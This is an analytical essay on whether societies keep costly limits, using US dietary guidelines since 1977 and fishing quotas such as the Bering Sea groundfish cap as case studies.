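In *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), 96% of laboratory groups agreed to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third set up any way to enforce the agreement. The groups with enforcement typically earned about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest.

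Ostrom limited *Governing the commons* to renewable resources inside one country, with between 50 and 15,000 users who depend heavily on them for income. She left out cartels, as well as pollution that one group inflicts on another. She chose cases for the clear information they offered, so they are weak evidence of how often self-government succeeds. The later article with colleagues lists resources too large for one country to manage among the hardest problems still to come.

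The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. The countries Barrett studies cannot easily punish one another, whereas neighbours in a fishing town can. Ostrom found that strangers who cannot communicate behave much as the pessimistic theory predicts. The users she studied also had good reason to hold back, since the fish they spared were their own next catch. She refutes the claim that only a state or an owner can keep a limit. The idea that a limit lasts only if it benefits the people limited survives, though people will also spend their own money to punish a cheat.

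### Questions for the four cases

Princen and Maas could accept most of Ostrom's findings, and so could Barrett. The two sides disagree on four questions about limits that require people to give up a lot.

| Question | If societies can choose enough | If limits last only when they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Did behaviour change? | People did less than they would have done without the limit | People did roughly what they would have done anyway |
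| Did anyone give something up? | The people limited lost something that they wanted | They lost little, or somebody compensated them |
| Was the limit cheap? | Not necessarily; some expensive limits held | Yes, or someone could punish those who broke it |
| Did it last? | It survived a rise in the cost of keeping it | It loosened when the cost rose or the penalty weakened |

The first question depends on what would have happened without the limit. If a quantity was already falling before the limit, a continued fall does not show that the limit had an effect.

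Judging the cost of a limit takes two figures, what people expected to pay when they accepted it and what they actually paid. A society that accepts a limit it believes to be expensive has shown some willingness to give things up, even if the limit turns out to cost little. A limit can also lead to a cheap substitute for what it restricts, by giving firms a reason to look for one. If the substitute became cheap only after the limit was adopted, Barrett's first condition was a result of the restraint and cannot explain why people agreed to it.

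Congress could compel power companies and fishing boats to obey limits, so in those cases free-riding between firms matters less than why the law passed and who later tried to weaken it. The biologists of 1974 were in a position closer to that of Barrett's countries, because nobody could punish a laboratory that went ahead with the experiments. Dietary advice hardly fits the game, because a person who eats less sugar gets most of the health benefit. If people ignore the advice, free-riding is not the reason.

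## Dietary guidelines: whether advice to eat less changed what people ate

People who eat less benefit even if others don't, so diet is a likely place for advice alone to persuade a society to stop at enough. The United States government has been giving such advice since 1977.

### From eating more to eating less

Earlier American food guides dealt with shortage. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its first dietary advice, by W.O. Atwater, in 1894, and Atwater warned about overeating a few years later. But the guides that reached most households set minimums, according to Davis and Saltos in *Dietary Recommendations and How They Have Changed Over Time*. USDA's "Basic Seven" of 1943 helped families cope with wartime scarcity. Its "Basic Four" of 1956 called for at least two servings of milk a day, two of meat, four of fruit and vegetables and four of bread or cereal, and assumed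 that people would eat other food as well. By then many deficiency diseases had disappeared, partly because of education and partly because manufacturers added iodine to salt and B vitamins to flour.

The change of direction came from the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, which was set up in 1968 to deal with hunger and chaired by George McGovern of South Dakota. Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who advised the committee, thought it had "about run out of steam" by the mid-1970s because the food programmes it had promoted were already large. The committee's staff turned to heart disease, cancer and obesity. In February 1977 the committee published six targets in *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), and it revised them in a second edition that December.

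| Subject | February 1977 | December 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | No goal | Consume only as much as is expended; if overweight, eat less and exercise more |
| Carbohydrate | 55–60% of calories | 48% of calories from starches and naturally occurring sugars |
| Total fat | Down from 40% to 30% of calories | Same |
| Saturated fat | 10% of calories | Same |
| Cholesterol | 300 mg a day | Same, perhaps relaxed for young children, the elderly and women before menopause |
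| Sugar | 15% of calories | 10% of calories, counting only refined and processed sugar |
| Salt | 3 grams a day | 5 grams a day |
| Meat | Eat less meat, and more poultry and fish | Eat less animal fat, and choose meat, poultry and fish low in saturated fat |

The sugar goal changed less than it seems, because the second edition left out the sugars in fruit, vegetables and milk, which supplied 6% of calories. The new energy goal was a bigger change, because most of the original six goals were shares of total calories, which people can meet by eating more of other foods. Someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, including 800 from fat, gets 40% of their energy from fat. If they add 667 calories of bread and potatoes and give up nothing, fat's share falls to 30% and they meet the fat goal.

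### The meat industry and the doubters

In his foreword, Senator Robert Dole of Kansas, a cattle state, was pleased that the committee had dropped its advice to "eat less meat". The first edition's actual wording was "decrease consumption of meat". Meat and egg producers had each asked for a hearing and got one. The committee had also sought and printed the opinions of 24 experts whose names the National Live Stock and Meat Board had sent it.

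The timing suggests that the industry got the line removed, but Hegsted wrote in his memoir, *Washington- Dietary Guidelines*, that he did not object to the deletion because he knew there was "very little direct evidence" for the advice. He had told the committee in 1976 that Americans should eat less meat, and he still thought so in the early 1990s. He also remembered Dole losing patience with the beef producers and telling them that he was not sure he wanted to represent them. Hegsted was writing partly from memory, and he dates the arrival of the first draft to about June 1977, four months after the committee had published it. Still, he had no reason to exaggerate the case against his own advice.

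Many scientists objected to more than the line about meat. E.H. Ahrens, a cholesterol researcher at Rockefeller University, told the committee that advising the public to change its diet to prevent heart disease was "premature, hence unwise". The American Medical Association called the evidence of benefit inconclusive and warned of possible harm. Robert Levy, who directed the government's heart institute, supported prevention but testified that lowering cholesterol had not yet reduced heart attacks or deaths in any trial. But a survey of more than 200 scientists in 23 countries found that 92% thought they knew enough to recommend a moderate change in diet.

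Hegsted answered by reversing the burden of proof, which Princen calls reverse onus. At the press conference in January 1977, he said that nobody had planned the American diet and that it had come about through affluence, productive farmers and the food industry. The question was therefore "not why should we change our diet but why not?", and he could identify no risk in eating less meat, fat, sugar and salt. He also had a statistical argument for advising everybody. A 5% fall in average blood cholesterol would make little difference to any one person, but he expected it to cut heart disease across the population by 10–15%. Ahrens and the medical association instead wanted doctors to find the people at risk and advise them individually.

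USDA did not adopt the Goals, because the diet they recommended differed so much from what Americans usually ate. Hegsted took a job there, and in 1980 USDA and the health department issued the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The seven guidelines were, in his words, "about as general and non-quantitative as we could make them". Three of them told readers to avoid "too much" of something, advice that hardly anyone could dispute or be shown to have ignored. Producers of meat, milk and eggs were furious anyway. The Food and Nutrition Board, the scientific panel that had set the country's nutrient standards since the 1940s, replied that there was too little evidence to tell everyone to eat less fat and cholesterol.

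The 1990 edition restored numerical limits, with total fat at 30% of calories or less and saturated fat below 10%. That year Congress also required a new edition at least every five years. Later editions relaxed some limits. The 2005 edition replaced the total-fat limit with a range of 20–35%, and the 2015–2020 edition dropped the 300 mg cholesterol limit.

### What happened to weight and calories

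The government's best evidence on obesity comes from a survey that measures people's height and weight instead of asking for them. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) gives the survey's results for Americans aged 20 to 74.

| Survey years | Obese | Severely obese |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| 1976–80 | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| 1988–94 | 23.2% | 3.0% |
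| 1999–2000 | 30.9% | 5.0% |
| 2017–18 | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| 2021–23 | 40.8% | 10.2% |

Obesity barely rose in the twenty years before the government began telling people to avoid excess, and then almost tripled. Some critics blame the advice, arguing that people who avoided fat ate more starch and sugar. The dates fit that theory and many others, since food also became cheaper and restaurant portions larger. The small fall in obesity after 2018 is within the survey's margin of error.

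Evidence on how much people eat is worse. USDA estimates the food supply, subtracts waste and other losses, and divides the rest by the population. *Food availability of glucose and fat, but not fructose, increased*, a study of that series, gives 2,137 calories per person per day for 1970. *A Look at Calorie Sources in the American Diet*, in USDA's magazine *Amber Waves*, gives 2,545 for 2000 and 2,481 for 2010. By these estimates, Americans ate about 400 more calories a day in 2000 than in 1970, and no more in 2010 than in 2000.

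Archer, Thomas and colleagues (2016) tested USDA's series against body weight in *The Validity of US Nutritional Surveillance*. Over a year, most adults eat about as much energy as they burn, and standard equations estimate the energy burned from age, sex, height, weight and activity. The researchers applied these equations to about 63,000 adults in the same national survey and compared the results with USDA's figures. In the 1970s, USDA's figure was up to 205 calories a day below what people needed to maintain their weight. By the 2000s, it was up to 189 above, or 328 if people were sedentary.

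They then calculated what would have happened if Americans had eaten the amounts USDA estimated. A typical 35-year-old would have lost between 12 and 36 kilograms during the 1970s and gained between 42 and 98 kilograms from 1988 to 2010. In fact, the average man of that age gained 10 kilograms over the whole period and the average woman 9. Coca-Cola, which stands to gain from doubts about calorie estimates, paid for part of the study. But USDA ERS's *Food Availability Per Capita Data System* also describes the series as preliminary, because its estimates of food losses need improvement.

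Surveys that ask people what they eat are no better. The USDA trend roughly matches the national diet survey only after a correction for under-reporting by obese people. In *Validity of U.S. Nutritional Surveillance*, Archer, Hand and Blair (2013) compared the survey's answers from 1971 to 2010 with the energy a body needs and concluded that most were physiologically implausible.

Archer and colleagues' figures nevertheless give a rough idea of the change. Heavier bodies burn more, so at a constant, low level of activity the average adult needed 2,265 calories a day in the early 1970s and 2,422 by 2010, an increase of 157. If people also became sedentary over that time, they needed only 2,281, an increase of 16. Both estimates are increases, but the true rise in eating was probably well below USDA's 400 calories and may have been close to zero. Americans still ate enough more than they burned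 to gain weight, which the goal added in December 1977 was meant to prevent.

The mix of foods changed a little, and only partly as advised. Between 2000 and 2010, according to Amber Waves, calories from added sugar fell 11% and calories from red meat also fell. But calories from vegetables fell 11% too, and calories from added fats and oils rose from 480 to 518 a day. Fat's share of calories had been falling since the 1970s, but mostly because people ate more calories in total, as in the bread-and-potatoes example. In the national diet survey, fat fell from 37% of men's reported calories in the early 1970s to 33% in 1999–2000. Their total rose by about 170 calories a day over the same period, so their reported fat intake fell by about 5%. Women also reported 33% in 1999–2000, but their total calories had risen so much that their fat intake was up by about a tenth.

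### A trial of the advice on fat

The largest test of whether people can follow the advice to eat less fat, and whether doing so helps them, was part of the US government-funded Women's Health Initiative. Between 1993 and 1998 the trial enrolled 48,835 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79 who were getting at least 32% of their calories from fat. Researchers randomly assigned 40% of them to a programme that aimed to cut fat to 20% of calories and increase fruit, vegetables and grains. These women attended 18 group sessions in the first year and four a year after that. The other 60% received a copy of the *Dietary Guidelines* and other printed health material.

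The trained group cut fat from about 38% of calories to 24% in the first year, but was back up to 29% by the sixth. On average, they never reached the target, despite getting more help than any government could give a whole population. The women who received only the printed advice were at 35% after one year and 37% after six, almost where they had started. Most of them had probably heard the advice before, so the trial measured the effect of an additional leaflet, not of the whole campaign since 1977.

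After about eight years, the trained group's rate of heart disease was 3% lower than the other group's and its rate of stroke was 2% higher, but chance could easily explain either difference. Its rate of breast cancer was 9% lower, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance, although a follow-up of almost 20 years found 21% fewer deaths from the disease. Its members weighed, on average, about 2 kilograms less than the others after a year and 0.4 kilograms less after seven and a half years.

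Supporters of the advice reasonably reply that the programme cut all fats, including unsaturated ones, and lowered saturated fat by only about 3% of calories, too little to reduce blood cholesterol much. The result therefore weakens the case for the 30% target more than the case for replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat, another of the committee's 1977 recommendations. It also supports Ahrens's complaint that the advice went beyond the evidence.

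### Changing the food instead

Beverly Winikoff of the Rockefeller Foundation, one of McGovern's advisers, had doubted that information would be enough. She told the January 1977 press conference that schools were teaching nutrition while selling candy from machines, and that education needed policies that made it easier to act on. Some later measures changed the food itself, so that people ate differently whether or not they were paying attention.

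Britain reduced the salt in bread, sauces and other prepared food, which supply most of the salt people eat. From 2006 the Food Standards Agency set voluntary targets for about 80 kinds of food, and manufacturers cut the salt in steps small enough that few customers noticed. The average adult's intake fell 15%, from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011, according to urine samples, which are much more reliable than people's memories. The agency also ran an advertising campaign, so reformulation may not explain the whole fall. But Americans, who had heard official advice about salt for longer and had no reformulation programme, went on eating between 8 and 9 grams. British intake then stopped falling. In 2011 ministers moved the targets into a looser agreement with the food industry, and by 2018–19 intake was 8.4 grams, well above the official maximum of 6.

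Trans fats are a clearer case. Partly hydrogenating vegetable oil makes a cheap solid fat, but it also creates trans fats, which raise harmful cholesterol. The Senate committee had listed hydrogenation as an unanswered question in December 1977, and by the 1990s researchers had strong evidence that trans fats contribute to heart disease. In 2003, Denmark limited them to 2% of the fat in any food. New York City restricted them in restaurants from 2007, and the trans fat in the average fast-food lunch there fell from 2.9 grams to 0.5 grams in two years. Hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes fell 6% further in New York counties with restrictions than in those without.

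The US government required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, which gave firms a reason to remove them. The level in the blood of white American adults fell 58% between 2000 and 2009, before federal regulators decided in 2015 to end most uses of the oils that contained trans fat as a by-product. No advice on fat, sugar or calories has produced a change of that size. But diners gave up almost nothing, because they could eat as many doughnuts as before, and doughnuts fried in a different oil taste much the same.

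### Drugs that reduce appetite

Semaglutide and other GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that makes people feel full. In a trial of 1,961 overweight or obese adults, those who injected semaglutide lost 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those who injected a placebo. Both groups received regular counselling on diet and exercise, so the 2.4% is roughly what advice achieved without the drug.

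In Gallup polls that ask Americans for their height and weight, the obesity rate fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.4% in 2026. *GLP-1 drugs cut US obesity from 39.9% to 36.4%* (The News International, 2026) attributes the fall to the drugs, but the poll cannot prove that they caused it. The share of adults taking the drugs for weight loss rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 11% in 2026 (Scott, 2026, *GLP-1 Drug Use Triples In Two Years As American Obesity Rate Falls*). Gallup also found that 15% have tried them (Witters, 2026, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*).

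The drugs could account for the whole decline if about a third of current users had dropped below the threshold for obesity. That is plausible, since losing 15% of their weight would bring anybody with a body mass index up to about 35 below the threshold of 30. But people tend to understate their weight, and the published data from the survey that weighs them end in August 2023, when far fewer people were taking the drugs.

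If drugs such as semaglutide caused the first substantial fall in American obesity on record, they did so by reducing how much people want to eat. The fall would then be poor evidence that societies can accept less of something they still want.

### The guidelines of January 2026

The health and agriculture departments published the current edition, for 2025–2030, in January 2026 under the slogan "eat real food". In 2024, an advisory committee of 20 scientists had recommended more beans and lentils and less red and processed meat. The departments set aside most of the committee's advice and relied on new reviews. The official *History of Dietary Guidance Development in the United States* lists these as "additional scientific reviews" of 2025.

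The departments told Americans to eat 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day for each kilogram of body weight. The long-standing allowance is 0.8 grams, so the recommendation for a 70-kilogram person rose from 56 grams a day to between 84 and 112. In December 1977 the Senate committee had observed that Americans already ate almost twice the protein they needed. The departments also recommended three servings a day of full-fat dairy, reversing almost fifty years of advice to choose low-fat milk. They kept the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories and gave stricter advice than before on added sugar and highly processed food.

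These recommendations are hard to follow together. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit allows about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams, and a tablespoon of butter, which the departments list as an acceptable cooking fat, adds another 7. That leaves about one gram for meat, cheese and everything else.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, later said obesity had fallen 3% in the last year and suggested the administration deserved some of the credit. Cuno-Booth (2026), in *Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop*, found that the poll he seemed to be using showed a decline over several years that began well before the administration took office.

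The official norm has therefore changed twice, from eating more to eating less and then, for protein and dairy, partway back. Americans did not follow the first change in the most important respect, because they kept eating more energy than they used. They might have become even heavier without the advice, and this is hard to rule out because no similar country went without any, but the evidence for it is thin. Where consumption did change sharply, someone had changed the recipes of foods or people's appetites.

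The 10% limit on saturated fat has lasted better than the rest of the 1977 advice. It has survived lobbying, a trial that did not support it and an administration that favors beef and butter, but a limit is easy to keep when nobody has to follow it. School lunches are an exception, because federal rules hold them to the limit. In the same month that the departments reaffirmed it for everyone else, Donald Trump signed a law that lets schools serve whole milk again and does not count the fat in that milk toward the limit.

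## Fishing quotas: whether a catch limit gives anything up

A quota is a much stronger limit than dietary advice because a boat that lands more than its quota breaks the law. But the fleet gives up nothing if the quota is more than its boats could catch, and boats that leave fish in the sea this year may catch them, or their offspring, later. Whether a quota makes anyone give something up depends on how much the stock can yield, and for how long.

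### The most a stock can yield

Fish populations grow fastest when they are neither small nor crowded. A small stock produces few young, while in a crowded one food runs short and deaths roughly cancel births. In 1954 the American biologist M. B. Schaefer put this into a formula. If B is the weight of the stock, K the weight it would reach if nobody fished, and r the rate at which it grows when it is small, then

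yearly growth = rB(1 − B/K)

Boats can take that growth every year without shrinking the stock.

An invented stock with a K of 1,000,000 tonnes and an r of 0.4 grows by 64,000 tonnes a year when it stands at either 200,000 or 800,000 tonnes. Its growth peaks at 100,000 tonnes a year, when the stock is at 500,000 tonnes. Growth always peaks at half of K, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, or MSY.

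If the boats take 90,000 tonnes a year instead, the stock grows to about 658,000 tonnes, where its yearly growth has slowed to match the catch. The fleet catches a tenth less, but fishing is cheaper because the water holds almost a third more fish and each haul brings up more. Suppose fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and the fleet spends $60 million to land 100,000 tonnes, leaving a profit of $40 million. A fleet that cared only about money would choose to land 90,000 tonnes, because catching them from the larger stock takes about 32% less fishing, which cuts the cost to about $41 million and raises the profit to $49 million.

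The smaller catch also protects against errors in estimating r, which nobody knows exactly. If r is really 0.38, the most the stock can yield is 95,000 tonnes, and a fleet that keeps taking 100,000 is overfishing without knowing it.

| Yearly catch | Stock at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 447,000 | 368,000 | 145,000 |
| 90,000 | 500,000 | 547,000 | 581,000 | 600,000 |

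The boats taking 100,000 tonnes catch the last fish in the 33rd year. Real managers revise the catch as surveys come in, but for the first ten years this stock shrinks by only about 1% a year, which a survey could easily miss. A fixed catch is also safe only if the stock is large enough. Even with r at 0.4, catching 90,000 tonnes a year would wipe out a stock that had already fallen below 342,000 tonnes, because a stock that small grows by less than the catch.

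### A policy before it was a formula

Governments adopted MSY before Schaefer published his formula. In 1949 Wilbert Chapman, who ran fisheries policy at the US State Department, printed a bell-shaped curve of sustainable catch against fishing effort in the department's magazine. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, note that he never justified its shape. Both sides of the curve suited American fleets. The left side represented "inadequate" fishing, which is how Chapman described fishing for tuna off Central and South America, which American boats wanted to catch. The right side represented "excessive" fishing, which is how he described fishing for Alaska salmon, which Japanese boats wanted to catch.

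The historian Carmel Finley (2011), in *All the Fish in the Sea*, argues that MSY was a tool of government before it was science. After the Second World War the United States wanted its ships, planes and fishing boats to move freely, while Chile, Ecuador and Peru were preparing to claim the sea out to 200 miles. Chapman's curve gave those countries no conservation grounds for keeping American tuna boats out. It even made restraint look like a fault, since Chapman had written in 1948 that "less fishing is wasteful" because the spare fish die anyway. The fisheries scientist Alan Longhurst, in *Mismanagement of Marine Fisheries*, adds that the United States signed three treaties naming MSY as the goal in early 1949, five years before Schaefer's paper came out.

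The dates largely support Finley, but Schaefer had worked out his model in the mid-1940s, according to Longhurst, and he advised the State Department. The policy therefore came before the published science, but not before all of the science. The formula's suspect origin also doesn't make it wrong.

Peter Larkin, a Canadian biologist, criticized MSY in his 1977 paper "An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield." He argued that it encouraged excessive catches and ignored both the cost of fishing and other species. Longhurst thinks too few people took him seriously at the time.

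Pauly and Froese reply that Larkin declared the concept dead too early, and that much of the damage came from people who had altered it. Later versions of the formula let managers place the peak at 30–40% of K instead of 50%. In the example above, a stock of 350,000 tonnes would then pass as healthy. Managers also applied a single MSY to separate groups of fish. In New Zealand they counted the orange roughy (a slow-growing deep-sea fish) on separate underwater mountains as one stock, and many of those groups collapsed. Sidney Holt, a British biologist who loathed MSY, also objected that a stock has no single MSY, because the figure depends on how young the fish are when boats catch them. Pauly and Froese accept this but still think Schaefer's original is a better guide than most of what replaced it.

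### From a target to a ceiling

Managers who aim for MSY and hit it on average will have a stock below the most productive size about half the time. Pauly and Froese therefore want governments to treat MSY as a limit to stay under, and to keep stocks near 60% of K. In the example, a stock of 600,000 tonnes yields 96,000 tonnes a year, so the fleet gives up 4% of the maximum catch to keep an extra 100,000 tonnes of fish in the water.

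Many governments have moved the same way. In the 1980s, New Zealand adopted a policy of taking a constant two-thirds of the calculated MSY, which in the example would let the stock settle near 789,000 tonnes. A 1995 United Nations agreement on fish that cross national borders required states to keep the risk of exceeding such limits very low. The European Union's 2013 fisheries law aims for stocks larger than the size that produces the MSY, and Australia aims for the catch that earns the most money.

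American managers now set three figures for each stock. The overfishing limit is roughly the catch at the MSY rate of fishing. The acceptable biological catch is lower, to allow for errors in the science. The total allowable catch, which is the legal limit, can be lower still. For Bering Sea pollock in 2026, the figures are 2,496,000, 2,036,000 and 1,375,000 tonnes.

A careful maximizer would also leave a margin for error and catch less than MSY to save fuel, so none of these changes shows that a society has decided it has enough fish. The gap between the second and third pollock figures is harder to explain this way, because scientists have already allowed for their own uncertainty in the second.

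### Two million tonnes

That gap comes mostly from a cap on the total catch of groundfish (species that live on or near the seabed) in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. Most of the catch is pollock, the white fish in many fish fingers. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, one of eight regional bodies that Congress created in 1976, manages the fishery with the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). In 1990, seven of the council's eleven voting members came from the private sector, mostly from fishing and seafood groups, so some of the people setting the limit would have to follow it.

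In May 1982 the council replaced its separate plan for each species with a permitted range for the total catch. According to David Witherell's *Notes on the BSAI Groundfish 2 million mt OY limit*, a briefing for the council, it inferred from average catches between 1968 and 1977 that the maximum sustainable yield was 1.7 to 2.4 million tonnes. It then reduced both figures by 15%, to 1.4 and 2.0 million tonnes, and the range took effect in January 1984. The council still sets a limit for every species, but the limits must add up to no more than 2 million tonnes.

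At first Americans gave up almost nothing under the cap. US processors handled 48,000 tonnes of Bering Sea groundfish in 1984, about 2% of the cap. Most of the rest went to foreign fleets and to "joint ventures", in which American boats sold their catch to foreign factory ships.

GAO (1991), Congress's auditor, found that the estimated total acceptable catch for all species rose from 2.25 million tonnes in 1984 to 2.94 million in 1990, partly because scientists had better surveys and partly because there were more fish. Studies indicated that boats could have taken 3 million tonnes in 1990. In 1988 the council's own scientific committee calculated that the original method, a 15% reduction, would now give a range of 2.2 to 2.9 million tonnes, but the council kept the old limit and turned down six requests to raise it.

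| Date | Who asked | Cap requested (tonnes) | Vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Japanese Fisheries' Association | 2.5 million | 8–3 |
| January 1986 | Japanese trawler owners | 2.4 million | 11–0 |
| October 1986 | Mid-Water Trawlers' Cooperative | 2.4 million | 6–5 |
| 1987 | Seven fishery associations and the NMFS regional director | Sum of acceptable catches | 9–2 |
| September 1988 | American High Seas Fisheries' Association | Sum of acceptable catches | 11–0 |
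| August 1990 | Long John Silver's, a fried-fish chain | Sum of acceptable catches | Not considered |

### Why the council refused

The best-documented reason is that a 1984 policy committed the council to work "toward the total elimination of foreign fishing and processing". American processors could not yet handle 2 million tonnes, so any increase would have gone to foreign fleets and joint ventures, whose fish would then have competed with the American catch. The industry also pushed hard to exclude foreigners. Between 1984 and 1990, processors in the Bering Sea and the neighbouring Gulf of Alaska said they would need 8.7 million tonnes of groundfish but used 4.9 million. Officials and company representatives told GAO that the main purpose of the inflated figures was to leave less for everyone else. The tactic worked, and Japan's American pollock allocation fell from 942,000 tonnes in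 1981 to 675 tonnes in the first half of 1987, according to an earlier GAO report.

Council members also said that the cap supported prices, especially for Pacific cod, and kept more boats from joining a fleet they already thought was too large. This fits the argument that limits last when the people they restrict profit from them. The United States controls fishing out to 200 miles from its coast, so foreign boats could not take the fish that Americans left.

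Poor data was a good reason in 1984 but a weaker one each year after that. By 1986 observers accompanied foreign vessels in the Bering Sea on about 94% of their fishing days. But American boats carried hardly any observers until 1990, and nobody knew how much foreign fleets were taking in international waters just beyond the boundary. That worry was justified, because the pollock there collapsed in the early 1990s.

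The remaining reasons were ecological. More groundfish boats would have accidentally caught more of the crab and halibut that other fishermen depend on, and Steller sea lions eat pollock. These concerns may have been sincere, but a low cap also served the interests of American processors, so nobody at the time had to choose between the two.

Independent experts who reviewed the fishery in 2002 wrote that the 15% reduction, officially meant to protect the ecosystem, "appears to be arbitrary". They also reported a different account from a scientist, who recalled that the council chose 2 million because the ecosystem had shown signs of stress in earlier years when catches were higher. If so, the council may have used the percentage to justify a number it already had in mind.

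An arbitrary cap may have lasted better than a well-founded one, because a cap tied to the scientific estimates would have risen with them, by up to 45% in 1988. Some members had already argued in 1985 that once the cap went up, they would be under pressure to keep it there even if stocks fell.

### After the foreign fleets had gone

By 1991 American processors had the whole catch, and the council had lost its best-documented reason for the cap. The cap is still 2 million tonnes 35 years later, which suggests that shutting out foreigners was not its only purpose. Otherwise, the American industry should soon have asked for more fish and got it.

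Part of the explanation is that Congress wrote the cap of 2 million tonnes into law in 2004. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska called it one of the council's longest-standing conservation measures. The same law gave the pollock around the Aleutian Islands to the Aleut Corporation, a company owned by Alaska Natives, to help the town of Adak. To keep existing boats from losing fish, the law let the council add this pollock on top of the cap until 2008. In February 2004 the council voted 8 to 3 against even studying that option, so the Aleut Corporation's fish had to come out of the 2 million tonnes that other boats were sharing.

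The council's refusal to exceed the cap is the best evidence that its members valued the cap for its own sake. They had permission to exceed it, no foreign fleet stood to gain, and refusing took fish from existing American boats. The amount was small, however. The Aleutian pollock limit for 2026 is 19,000 tonnes, about 1% of the cap.

Since 2004 only Congress has been able to raise the cap, so its survival is weaker evidence of what the council would choose. *Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands Optimum Yield Range for Groundfish Species*, a 2024 summary by NOAA Fisheries (also called NMFS), says the cap has made catches steadier and the region's fisheries more valuable, which helps boat owners and their lenders plan. The drawbacks it lists are that the cap is still based on average catches from 1968 to 1977 and that it has kept catches of some species below what boats could have taken.

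### How much fish the cap costs now

In NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2025), which proposes the 2026 limits, the cap appears to put more than a third of the available fish off limits to the fleet.

| Species | Acceptable catch (tonnes) | Legal limit (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock, Bering Sea | 2,036,000 | 1,375,000 | 661,000 |
| Yellowfin sole | 267,639 | 145,000 | 122,639 |
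| Rock sole | 158,225 | 75,000 | 83,225 |
| Arrowtooth flounder | 87,035 | 14,000 | 73,035 |
| Pacific cod, Bering Sea | 141,520 | 123,077 | 18,443 |
| All groundfish | 3,188,585 | 1,999,999 | 1,188,586 |

The cap gives up less than the full 1.19 million tonnes, because some of the species eat one another and nobody could take all of them at their maximum for long. Pauly and Froese warn against adding up single-species figures for this reason. NOAA Fisheries cites a 2020 projection in which the breeding stock of every fished species declined without the cap, so leaving some of that tonnage uncaught sustains later catches.

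Boats would not have caught some of the rest anyway. Much of it is flatfish, and limits on accidentally caught halibut often stop the flatfish boats first. Cod boats lose nothing to the cap, because the 18,443-tonne difference between the two cod figures goes to a fishery that the State of Alaska runs in its own waters.

KUCB (2025), the public radio station in the fishing port of Unalaska, reported that the pollock fleet had recently had trouble catching its whole quota, so a higher limit would have been worth little in those years. The boats did better in 2026. Alaska News' *Bering Sea pollock fleet nears its 2026 limits* (2026) reported that different parts of the fleet had caught 85% to 99% of their quotas by early October, with about three weeks of the season left, so the cap probably held some boats back this year.

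Higher prices may make up for part of the American fleet's lost income, but probably not all of it. Landing 3.19 million tonnes instead of 2 million would bring in more revenue unless the average price fell by more than 37%. The extra fishing would also cost money, so a smaller fall would wipe out the gain in profit.

The same council manages the Gulf of Alaska, where its cap of 800,000 tonnes does not reduce the catch. Catches in the 1980s never came close to it. For 2025 the limits for individual species there added up to 514,619 tonnes, and by early November boats had landed less than half of that, according to the Juneau Empire's *Without completed 2025 reports, federal fishery managers use last year's data* (2025).

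### The pollock limit that stayed put

The council had to set the 2026 limits without new stock assessments, because a government shutdown in late 2025 had stopped NMFS scientists from finishing them. The trade magazine National Fisherman reported that the surveys they had completed showed a 30% drop in the weight of the pollock stock. KUCB reported about a third fewer older fish, though many young ones were growing up. The council kept the pollock limit at its 2025 level of 1,375,000 tonnes.

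Its executive director, Diana Evans, explained that the scientific committee had seen no need for an extra margin because the cap already provided one. If the acceptable pollock catch fell by 30%, in line with the stock, it would be about 1,425,000 tonnes, still above the limit but only by 50,000. A fleet already catching the full acceptable amount would have had to cut its catch deeply, or would have overfished while it waited for the data.

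But the council also used the margin as a reason not to take less. It treats 2 million tonnes as a target as well as a limit. The species limits added up to the full cap every year from 1984 to 1990, and do so again for 2025, 2026 and 2027. When the council raised one cod limit by 519 tonnes last December, it cut another species' limit by 518 tonnes to make room. One commenter asked NMFS to choose the bottom of the legal range, 1.4 million tonnes, because so much about the ecosystem was uncertain. NMFS refused in its final rule, *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2026), published in March, replying that the total was already 37% below the acceptable catch and that the top of the range would bring the country the most benefit.

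Cod boats have no such margin, since they already catch as much as scientists consider acceptable. This year's survey found the fewest cod in the eastern Bering Sea since 1989, and federal scientists want to cut the acceptable catch for 2027 by 12.5%, to 123,787 tonnes, according to Alaska News' *Scientists call for lower Bering Sea cod limit* (2026). The council is due to vote in December 2026. If it agrees and the state keeps its present share, the federal limit will fall from about 123,000 tonnes to about 108,000, and the cod boats will lose the full 15,000 or so tonnes at once.

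## Fishing quotas in practice: what enforced them and what loosens them

Groundfish boats off Washington, Oregon and California have lost far more than the Bering Sea cod boats may lose in 2027. Starting in 2000, regulators cut the catch of ten depleted species there to almost nothing, and the last of the ten did not recover until 2025. The West Coast is a better guide to what keeps a limit in place when it causes losses, because its limits took away fish that boats had been landing and selling, while the Bering Sea cap mostly leaves surplus fish uncaught.

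### A law that got stricter

Congress passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act in 1976 largely to push foreign boats out of the waters within 200 miles of the coast. The act also required the new regional councils to prevent overfishing, but gave them wide discretion to weigh that against fishers' incomes. Congress has since removed much of that discretion. A 1996 amendment required councils to rebuild any depleted stock, within ten years if the fish can breed that fast. A 2006 amendment required an annual catch limit in nearly every managed fishery and forbade councils to set it above their scientists' advice. NRDC's *The Magnuson-Stevens Act Turns 50*, an environmental group's account of the law, attributes the 2006 rule to continuing overfishing, particularly in New England.

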